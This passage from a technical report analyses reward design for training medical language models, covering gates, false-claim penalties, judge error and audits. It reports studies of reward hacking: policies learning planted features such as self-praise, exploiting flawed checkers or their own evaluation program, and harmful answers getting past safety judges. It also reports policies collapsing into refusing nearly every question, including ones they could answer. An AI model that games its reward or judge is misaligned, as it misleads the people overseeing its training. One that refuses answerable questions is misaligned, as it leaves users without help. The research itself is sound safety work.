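A gate prevents this by setting the whole score to zero when the dose is wrong, so A keeps its 0.53 and B gets 0. But the result then depends only on the dose check.

Suppose the check wrongly passes B with probability f. B scores 1.0 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so its expected score is f, and it beats A on average once f exceeds 0.53. If the check also wrongly rejects A with probability b, A's expected score falls to 0.53 × (1 − b). With b = 0.2, B has the higher expected score once f exceeds 0.43. The threshold is slightly different under GRPO, because the size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter in a group of only A and B. If the check always accepts A, training on such groups favors B once f exceeds 0.5.

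Of the six judges that Ghafouri tested on clinical records, only MedGemma would have come near these thresholds, with f at about 0.44.

The miss rate f can be low on average but close to 1 for a single drug if the judge has learned the wrong dose for it. The gate then gives B full marks and gives nothing to any answer with the right dose, however good the rest of it is. A weighted sum would still give those answers partial credit. A gate therefore works better for facts that a program can check against a trusted source, such as a maximum dose, than for facts that a judge has to recall from training.

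Developers also can't make every check a gate. If each gate independently rejects 10 percent of correct answers, a fully correct answer passes five gates 59 percent of the time and 20 gates only 12 percent of the time. Gates can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If the policy gives the right dose in one answer out of ten, even a dose gate that makes no errors will give all eight answers in a group a score of zero 43 percent of the time.

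The claim checker that Ji and colleagues used works like a weak gate, because it removes the whole reward only when the evidence contradicts the answer throughout. A developer could make it stricter by giving no reward to any answer with a contradicted claim about a dose or a drug interaction, while averaging the scores for the other claims.

### Pressure on whatever the reward leaves out

Measuring qualities separately lets a developer correct one of them, but the correction can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a public reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

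$$\text{reward} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ is now the strength of the length penalty. The experiments used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
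| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became less accurate and more confident. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the untrained model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

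One likely reason is that cautious answers are longer. At the strongest setting, an answer lost 0.8 points for every ten extra tokens, so "Probably avoid it, but ask a pharmacist" loses more points than a flat yes or no. Lamparth and colleagues point out that reward models tend to treat the absence of such hedging as confidence. The policy may also have had less room to work out the facts in shorter answers, which would explain some of the lost accuracy without any shift toward confidence. The experiment used one small model and does not separate these explanations.

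The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because the policy's answers after training may differ from those in the test. Two policies that start from different places can train on the same corrected reward and end up with different faults. In a survey of 30 published corrections, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out.

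They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring qualities that the correction did not target. For a medical policy with a gate on doses, these could include its stated confidence, its claims about drug interactions and the warnings it leaves out. The policy could still get worse in a way that nobody thought to measure.

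## Penalizing false claims more than silence

In most of the reward schemes described so far, a rejected answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so an unsure policy loses nothing by guessing. To discourage guessing, developers can give wrong answers a negative reward, so that a false claim scores worse than "I don't know". In theory, the size of the penalty determines how confident the policy must be before it answers. In practice, the judge's errors shift that threshold, and training often goes too far, until the policy answers almost nothing.

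### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. If the policy's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is

$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L$$

Answering beats silence when this is positive, which requires

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold t is 0.75. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.6, so the policy does better by abstaining. At 90 percent, the expected reward is +0.6. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

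With L = 0, the threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right beats silence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most training and evaluation works this way. Language models make up facts partly for the same reason students guess on hard exam questions. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding separate tests for made-up facts would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

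The threshold is much older than language models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to C. K. Chow, who published a 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections in automatic recognition.

Telling a model about the penalty does not seem to be enough to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned leading models of severe penalties for wrong answers to mathematical, medical and scientific questions, but the models almost never abstained. The researchers therefore made the penalty part of the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation.

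In the warfarin example, the policy wrote one false denial of the interaction, two true warnings and one "I don't know". If a correct judge gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, GRPO gives each warning an advantage of +1 and the denial and the abstention −1 each, so training discourages both equally. With a penalty of L = 3 for false claims, training discourages only the denial, which gets −1.68, while the abstention gets +0.15 and each warning +0.76.

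### How judge errors move the threshold

The policy pays the penalty when the judge rejects its answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. Let a again be the judge's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, and assume that the judge always recognizes an abstention. The judge then accepts an answer with probability

$$q(1-b) + (1-q)\,a = a + q(1-a-b)$$

Answering pays when this probability exceeds t. If a + b is below 1, the policy should therefore answer when

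$$q > \frac{t-a}{1-a-b}$$

This correction was calculated for this report from the definitions and is not a published result. It assumes the judge's errors are random. The table applies it to a penalty of L = 3.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Policy should answer when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 5% | 0 (always answer) |
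| 2% | 30% | 1.07 (never answer) |

The penalty stops deterring false answers once a, the rate at which the judge accepts them, reaches t, because even an answer the policy knows is false then has an expected reward of at least zero. If b, the rate at which the judge rejects right answers, exceeds 1/(1 + L), the confidence threshold for answering rises above 1, and the policy does best by never answering. That limit is 25 percent when the penalty L is 3, and 1 percent when L is 99, which should make the policy answer only when it is 99 percent sure. Severe penalties therefore need a judge that almost never rejects a right answer, and requiring every judge on a panel to agree makes those rejections more common.

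Without the source document, the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested rejected 43 percent of supported claims. They would therefore fail this requirement, and a policy facing a penalty of 3 should stay silent. With the document, the judges made fewer errors, which puts the threshold at about 0.82.

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the penalty L to restore a threshold of 0.75. In the table, L would have to rise from 3 to 3.2 for the judge with a = 0.2 and to 5.2 for the judge with a = 0.5, and fall to 1.1 for the harsh judge in the last row.

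No such adjustment works for a misconception, because the judge's error rates on that question are far from its average. If the judge scores answers as though warfarin and ibuprofen do not interact, it gives the false denial +1 and each true warning −3. GRPO then gives the denial an advantage of +1.26, the abstention +0.70 and each warning −0.98. The penalty therefore falls on the true answers, and training favors both denying the interaction and abstaining over warning the patient.

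### Why training overshoots

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tested rewards for abstaining by training two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" scored a value r that the researchers varied. Under this scoring, answering is better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

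| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold in theory | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Qwen changed gradually. With the highest abstention reward, its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but its right answers also fell from 67.5 to 48 percent. Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences are unreliable, but sampling error cannot explain Granite's change.

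An even smaller reward for refusing can lead a policy to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so an ideal policy would answer whenever it had more than a 5 percent chance of being right. The trained policy refused 99.9 percent of the time. A policy that had first learned from 5,000 example searches refused only 24 percent of questions, even with a higher refusal reward of 0.2.

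Part of the explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always have the higher reward, so their advantages are positive. When only two different rewards occur in a group, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap between them. If a fraction ρ of the answers gets the higher reward, the advantages are

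$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The penalty, L, appears in neither formula. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, whether L is 0.1 or 9. Such groups are common on hard questions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, groups of wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that affect abstention, and they pushed the policy toward silence before it could learn to answer better. In the worst case, the policy abstained on every question, so all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped.

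The rewards compared include the one from *TruthRL* (2025), which combines GRPO with a penalty of 1. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B answered biomedical questions after training on 19,200 general-knowledge questions.

| Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| TruthRL: 1, 0 or −1 | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
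| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |

The TruthRL reward nearly eliminated wrong answers but lowered the share of right answers by 17 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B trained with it abstained on 83 percent of general-knowledge questions. Per 100 biomedical questions, KARL gives 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones than TruthRL. If abstaining does no harm, TruthRL is therefore the better choice on these questions when one wrong answer does more harm than 3.4 right answers do good.

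KARL avoids the trap by making the reward for abstention depend on whether any answer in the group is right. If none is, abstention earns +1 and wrong answers earn −1. If at least one is, both earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the plain reward of 1 or 0, under which groups without a right answer have no effect. Using the plain reward for all questions in that stage made the policy stop abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

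This design has two weaknesses in medicine. On any question that the policy sometimes gets right, it penalizes guessing no more than abstaining. It is also very sensitive to the judge's false positives, because a single accepted falsehood marks the question as one the policy can answer. If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, and the judge accepts 10 percent of wrong answers at random, it will accept at least one 52 percent of the time, and the policy will then lose reward for abstaining.

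### Silence on questions the model can answer

GRPO's normalization is not the only cause of collapse. Che and colleagues show that a policy can stop answering questions it knows even without it. They treat the choice to answer as a switch that is on with probability p. The force that training exerts on the switch is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[(1+L)q - L\big]$$

The bracket is the expected reward for answering, so training should turn the switch on for questions the policy can answer correctly and off for the others. But the same network weights control the switch for every question. If answering everything would lose points on average, training the policy to stay silent on hard questions can also make it stay silent on easy ones.

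Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the policy has a 90 percent chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 20 percent chance for each hard one. With L = 4.5, answering earns an average of 0.45 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones. In simulations with these numbers, an ideal policy that could tell the two kinds apart fairly well would answer 47 percent of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. Its average reward rose toward zero as it stopped answering, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

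Once the policy rarely answers, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and the reward can hardly get it to answer again. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this, because its gradient contains the same factor and shrinks at the same rate.

Che and colleagues confirmed the effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. For 500 questions that the model usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run without reward updates from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also largely stopped answering within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

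GRPO adds a different problem when answers become rare. If one answer in a group of 16 is an attempt and the rest are abstentions, the attempt gets +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong. The effective penalty is therefore 1, whatever the developer chose, and the threshold for answering is 50 percent. With L = 4.5, the policy should abstain when its chance of being right is below 82 percent, yet these groups train it to answer whenever that chance is above 50 percent. Judge error with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05 lowers the threshold further, to 40 percent.

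TruthRL used a penalty of 1 from the start, so this effect did not change its threshold. Che and colleagues also suspect that TruthRL's training questions were easy enough that answering scored higher on average than abstaining, which would have prevented the collapse.

### Stating confidence or following a target

Che and colleagues propose to make the policy answer every question in training and also report its confidence, c. The developer applies the threshold only when people use the model. The training score is

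$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. On its own, it would reward the policy for getting hard questions wrong on purpose. An honest policy with a 30 percent chance of being right would score 0.79 on average, while one that was certainly wrong and reported zero confidence would score 1. With α = 2, the averages are 1.39 and 1, so trying to be right pays.

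With this score, the share of questions above the threshold that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and its accuracy also rose. The researchers took the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether it could state its confidence in words. They also limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. A fallible judge would teach the model to report the chance that the judge accepts its answer, a + q(1 − a − b), instead of the chance that the answer is right. For a misconception that the judge shares, the reported confidence would be close to 100 percent.

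Another approach lets the user set the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports training one model on randomly chosen targets, with a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for a target of t. An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. The paper reports that most groups in such training contain only one or two different rewards, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation erases the size of the penalty.

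They removed the division but kept subtracting the group's mean. Large penalties then made training unstable, and the penalty L rises from 9 for a target of 0.9 to 99 for a target of 0.99. So they multiplied all the rewards by a factor that gradually fell to 1 − t during training. At that point, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

On eight benchmarks, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's target accuracy from 10 to 90 percent increased its abstention rate from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, short of the 90 percent target. The method worked worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, a 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 points, out of a possible 45. A 90 percent target therefore does not guarantee accuracy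 on facts the model never learned, such as the dose of a rarely used drug.

These experiments provide little evidence about fallible judges. Jha, Che, He and their colleagues used questions whose known answers could determine each reward, and Reinforced Hesitation was also designed for such rewards. The *KARL* and search-agent experiments used language-model judges, but gave them known answers to compare against. None of the experiments varied the judge's error rate to measure the effect on abstention, so the corrected threshold remains untested.

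### A penalty that grows with success

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan whose training did use a fallible fact checker. Like the claim checkers described earlier, it labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain, and a separate judge scores the answer against a rubric. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + g(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}$$

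R_task is the rubric score, from 0 to 1. R_fact is the negative of the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, so it runs from −1 to 0. The factor g controls how much of the penalty applies and rises with the rubric score, from 0.007 at a score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95.

The developers wanted the model to learn to give useful answers before they penalized its errors heavily. In a comparison run, a fixed penalty reduced false claims by a similar amount but severely lowered the HealthBench score, an effect they call "penalty-induced conservatism". They also merged repeated claims so that the model could not make an error count for less by repeating other claims.

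| Baichuan-M3 | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The penalty roughly halved the refuted claims, with a loss of 1.1 points. The developers measured this with a more careful version of the training checker, so the measurement would not reveal errors that both versions make. A comparison with the model's internal knowledge suggests that training mainly removed false claims the model knew enough to avoid. Many of the remaining errors matched what the model "believed", so it could not avoid them by keeping to its own knowledge.

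The formula also barely penalizes false claims in weak answers. At a rubric score of 0.6, even a dangerous false claim lowers the reward by almost nothing. For answers with many errors, the reward can even fall as the rubric score rises. If 30 percent of the weighted claims fail the check, an answer with a rubric score of 0.75 gets a reward of about 0.75, while one with a score of 0.95 gets only 0.65. Baichuan-M3's error rates are well below that level, but a weaker policy might learn to keep its answers mediocre.

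To save time, the checker reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. Its developers acknowledge that it may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent, so a wrong dose could receive the verdict given to the right one.

### Matching the penalty to the harm

A single L penalizes a misspelled drug name as heavily as a tenfold overdose. If a developer wants the policy to be 50 percent sure before suggesting a follow-up visit and 99 percent sure before naming a dose, L should be 1 for the visit and 99 for the dose. Baichuan-M3's weights measure how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the answer, which the developers use as a sign of importance. They don't measure how much harm the claim could do.

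Its rubrics come closer, because each criterion can have a weight from −10 to +10. Suppose the four-part dose rubric from earlier, worth 15 points, also subtracts 10 points for an overdose. Baichuan's formula adds 10 to every total and divides by 25 to keep scores between 0 and 1. Answer A, with the right dose but no explanation, scores (8 + 10)/25 = 0.72. Answer B, the clear, well-explained overdose, scores (10 − 10 + 10)/25 = 0.40.

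The penalty puts the answers in the right order, but "I don't know" scores 10/25 = 0.40, the same as the overdose answer, whose other qualities offset the whole penalty. For a dangerous claim to score below silence, its penalty must exceed all the points the rest of the answer can earn. A hard gate does not achieve this either, because it gives the overdose answer a zero, the same score as an answer that meets no criteria.

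For conversations with patients, the developers multiply the reward for each exchange by a factor that depends on its worst fault, about 0.1 for a severe fault and 0.9 for a mild one. They then subtract the mean of the unpenalized rewards and divide by their standard deviation. If the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the conversation earned 0.8, a faultless exchange gets an advantage of +2, one with a mild fault +1.2, and one with a severe fault −5.2. The advantage therefore reflects the size of the penalty, which it would not in a GRPO group with only two rewards. However, their example of a severe fault is repetition, which is more annoying than dangerous for a patient. They list rare, high-risk errors among the unsolved problems.

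### What silence costs

The threshold t = L/(1 + L) assumes that silence does no harm. If an abstention costs S, answering is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{L-S}{1+L}$$

With L = 3, a silence penalty of S = 1 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, and S = 3 lowers it to zero. S might be small for a doctor who can look up the dose in a drug reference, and large for someone with chest pain who is deciding whether to call an ambulance and has nobody else to ask.

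In that case, L also depends on which answer is wrong. Calling an ambulance unnecessarily usually does far less harm than staying home during a heart attack. A policy should therefore need much less certainty to recommend emergency care than to rule it out, but a reward with one penalty for all wrong answers cannot teach this difference.

A policy can also abstain from only part of an answer. If it is unsure of a dose, it can decline to name one and still warn the user not to take more before speaking to a pharmacist. To reward this, the judge has to grade the warning and the missing dose separately. It also has to distinguish abstentions from hedged claims. If it treats "these drugs probably don't interact, but I'm not certain" as silence, the policy can avoid the penalty for false claims by hedging them.

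Mohamadi and colleagues suggest treating an abstention as a signal to ask another model or ask the same model again. A medical service could pass the question to a clinician, which would reduce S if a clinician were available in time. None of these training studies measured what happened to people whose questions went unanswered.

Some groups of people may also get fewer answers than others. Zhang and colleagues later based the reward for refusing on how often the model had answered each question correctly, and they warn that this could lead to more refusals on topics related to minority cultures and underrepresented groups. Patients with rare diseases could also get more refusals because a model may know little about their conditions, and they may have few other sources of advice.

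## Combining the safeguards and testing them during training

Reviews, gates and penalties all fail when the check behind them misses a false claim. Developers therefore need checks that miss different false claims, and need to keep testing those checks as the policy changes. One way to combine the safeguards has four steps.

| Step | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the judge before training | A judge that already accepts dangerous claims | Errors that the policy learns to trigger later |
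| Train on separately checked parts, with penalties for false claims | Good style making up for a false claim that a check detects | A false claim that every check accepts |
| Audit samples of answers with a check that never affects the reward | Unnoticed growth in claims that the training judge wrongly accepts | Claims that the audit also accepts, or that are too rare to appear in the sample |
| Stop the run and return to an earlier version of the model | Further reinforcement of a false claim | False claims that the earlier version already made |

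Only the second step changes the reward. The others determine whether a run starts, how long it lasts and which version of the model people use.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of false claims. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of false claims get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each check's misses are claims that all three miss, at least 5 percent get through, and adding more checks that also miss those claims does not lower that minimum.

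A less accurate check can then be more useful than a more accurate one. If the third check misses 20 percent of false claims, but independently of the other two, only about 1 percent get through (0.05 × 0.2, plus a little for unshared misses).

Real safety judges share about this many errors. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability, such as how likely an answer is to be harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, confidently missed about as many, including 15 of the same 30. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses. Using both judges would therefore let through 5.6 percent of the harmful answers instead of about 1 percent.

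These rates also change during training. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 wrong answers, of which 50 get past every check. If training removes 90 percent of the wrong answers that the checks catch and none of the others, only 145 wrong answers remain, but the checks miss 34 percent of them, up from 5 percent.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

A judge can agree fairly well with a reference across many questions and still be bad at comparing answers to the same question, which is the comparison GRPO makes. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores for all the answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would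 have made. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs. In an easier test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare the answers directly reduced ties to 4 percent and raised the improvement from 21 to 61 percent of the possible gain. Landesberg did not train a policy on these scores.

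*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did train policies, and found that more accurate judgments do not always produce better policies. The training used GRPO on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, and the judge either gave each criterion a yes-or-no verdict or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings but led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of answers gave the policy something to learn from.

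The gains were small, such as a rise from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench, and the policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The researchers also measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, which may share errors.

Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on general, scientific and coding tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

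The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanations with reference explanations. Between 37 and 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 20 to 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might correctly reject an answer claiming that warfarin and ibuprofen do not interact, but only because the answer was short. A policy could then earn a reward for the same claim by writing a longer answer.

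Two judges are too few to show that bad reasons caused the decline, and Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and graded against them. But the result fits *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a judge only to give correct verdicts made its reasoning less consistent with human reasoning. Rewarding both correct verdicts and consistent reasoning reversed this and improved the policy's creative-writing score on Arena-Hard by 7 percent. That score is weak evidence of quality, because the refusing policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained also scored very well on it.

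A judge's accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* seems to conflict with this result. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones, including on factuality. However, they measured factuality with another reward model that was only 78 percent accurate.

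A better test before training would use several of the policy's own answers to each question. Experts would mark the false ones, and the developer would count how often the judge scores a false answer above a true one, with separate figures for high-risk subjects such as drug doses.

### Testing a safety judge as a reward

Lee and colleagues go further and include a trial training run in the validation. Their method applies to judges that send uncertain cases to a stronger model. A harmful answer that the judge confidently approves never reaches the stronger model, so a policy could learn to write more such answers.

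The method has four stages:

1. Choose how confident the judge must be to decide alone. The researchers took the lowest threshold at which its confident verdicts were at least 95 percent accurate on 100 test answers, which was 0.93.
2. Find out which way the judge errs on answers labeled by people. All of Jev's confident errors on the main test were harmful answers that it passed.
3. Train a policy with the judge and track how many harmful answers the judge confidently passes. If their number falls significantly as a share of all answers to harmful requests, the judge passes. If it rises significantly, the judge fails.
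4. Have people label a sample of answers from late in training, especially if the third stage is inconclusive.

In the third stage, two other models identified the harmful answers, and their labels did not affect the reward. By the labels of the first, Qwen3Guard, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs where the reward was Jev's estimated probability that an answer was harmless. The drop was significant in seven of them. In the main Llama run, these answers fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of answers to harmful requests. But in most runs they made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained, as in the example with 145 wrong answers.

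The researchers then turned the same probabilities into a reward of 1 or 0. In both runs, confidently passed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Among request types, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, although the change in this category was not significant with the second model. On a standard test of resistance to harmful requests, the policies trained on this reward were still safer than the untrained model, so a developer who relied on that test would have accepted the reward.

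The two models' results also differed when an open classifier called WildGuard supplied the reward. Qwen3Guard's results showed no change, while gpt-oss-120b's showed a significant rise in one of two runs. Most of the answers that accounted for the rise began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content.

In the human audit, two people labeled 200 answers from two of the runs. Of the answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, they judged only 13.3 percent to be harmful, so the automatic count was much too high. The two people also often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21. Ten of the confidently passed answers had a final label of harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them.

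Judges change, so developers have to repeat these tests. When Jev's maker released a new version, the researchers regraded all 4,324 test answers for $0.14. The new version had almost the same blind spot, with 29 confident misses instead of 30.

Lee and colleagues set only the confidence threshold in advance and worked out the other pass criteria from the results. They also studied harmful content rather than false statements. A medical developer could use the same design to count false claims about doses, with a drug reference in place of Qwen3Guard.

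### Measuring false positives on current answers

The score can rise even as the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose 80 of a policy's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. It accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, for a score of 80. Later in training, the policy still gets 80 answers right, but its mistakes have become more convincing and the judge accepts 60 percent of them. The score rises to 88 because the judge now accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 4, although the policy is no more accurate than before.

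A judge's false-positive rate can vary widely with the model it judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge without a reference answer rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. The experiment compared fixed models and did not train any.

To measure the current false-positive rate, a developer must take a random sample of the policy's latest answers, find the wrong ones by a more reliable method, and count how many of those the judge accepted. Rare errors require large samples. If experts check 300 accepted answers and find no dangerous claim, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of accepted answers contain one. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, experts would have to check about 3,000 answers and again find none.

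The audit should not affect the reward, because the policy could then learn to satisfy it too. Occasionally using a trusted check to reward the policy does not always solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this with the flawed arithmetic checkers. Using a correct checker every tenth step was enough for flaws that had only limited the policy's accuracy. For the flaws that had caused collapse, they needed the correct checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

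Even an audit that never affects the reward can share the training judge's weaknesses, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it graded Liu and colleagues' refusing policy. An audit of medical answers therefore needs a different source of correct answers, such as a drug reference or physicians who answer the question before they see the policy's answer.

### An agent that reads the training logs

Developers can also look for suspicious changes in the answers themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that does this and tested it on training runs in which they had planted a flaw in the judge.

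They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise, certain words or a fixed format. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature. The model that learned to praise itself in medical answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

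Polite closing phrases took over the medical answers after about 68 training steps, and self-praise after about 460. Early in training, closing phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but self-praise was more common in bad answers. A short trial run could therefore miss a flaw that the policy exploits only later in training.

The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, proposed an explanation for the change, and searched for the step where the change began. It flagged all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Each run cost about $0.05 to analyze. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six.

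All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The researchers also planted only one flaw at a time, used one small policy and analyzed the logs after training. The agent does not correct the problems it finds.

The planted features were all visible in the style or wording of the answers. A policy could learn to deny that warfarin and ibuprofen interact without changing its style. The agent had no medical reference, so it would probably miss such a change. It can therefore supplement a factual audit but not replace one.

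### When to stop and go back

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on training time. DeepSeek, for example, used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the policy's word probabilities had moved too far from those of the starting model. Neither rule tests whether the answers are true. A policy may learn one dangerous falsehood with little change in its word probabilities, and a large change may come from learning correct facts.

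A more direct rule is to stop training when the training score rises but audited accuracy falls. In the Scale AI researchers' medical run with the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked around step 200, so a developer who followed this rule and returned to the best audited version would have kept the policy from about that step.

Small declines in accuracy can be due to chance. If each audit covers a different random set of 400 answers and the policy gets 80 percent right, accuracy has to fall by about 5.5 points before the drop is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Using the same questions each time reduces this noise, as long as the policy never trains on them. A developer could also wait for two declines in a row before acting, but should not apply that rule to a dangerous error. If experts confirm that the policy has started to recommend an overdose, further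 training could reinforce the mistake while the developer waits for the average to fall.

Going back is useful only if the developer also corrects the reward. Otherwise the policy will probably find the same error again. An improvement during training may also be temporary. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could alter their own evaluation program. These policies tried to exploit it and failed, returned to honest solutions, and later exploited it successfully.

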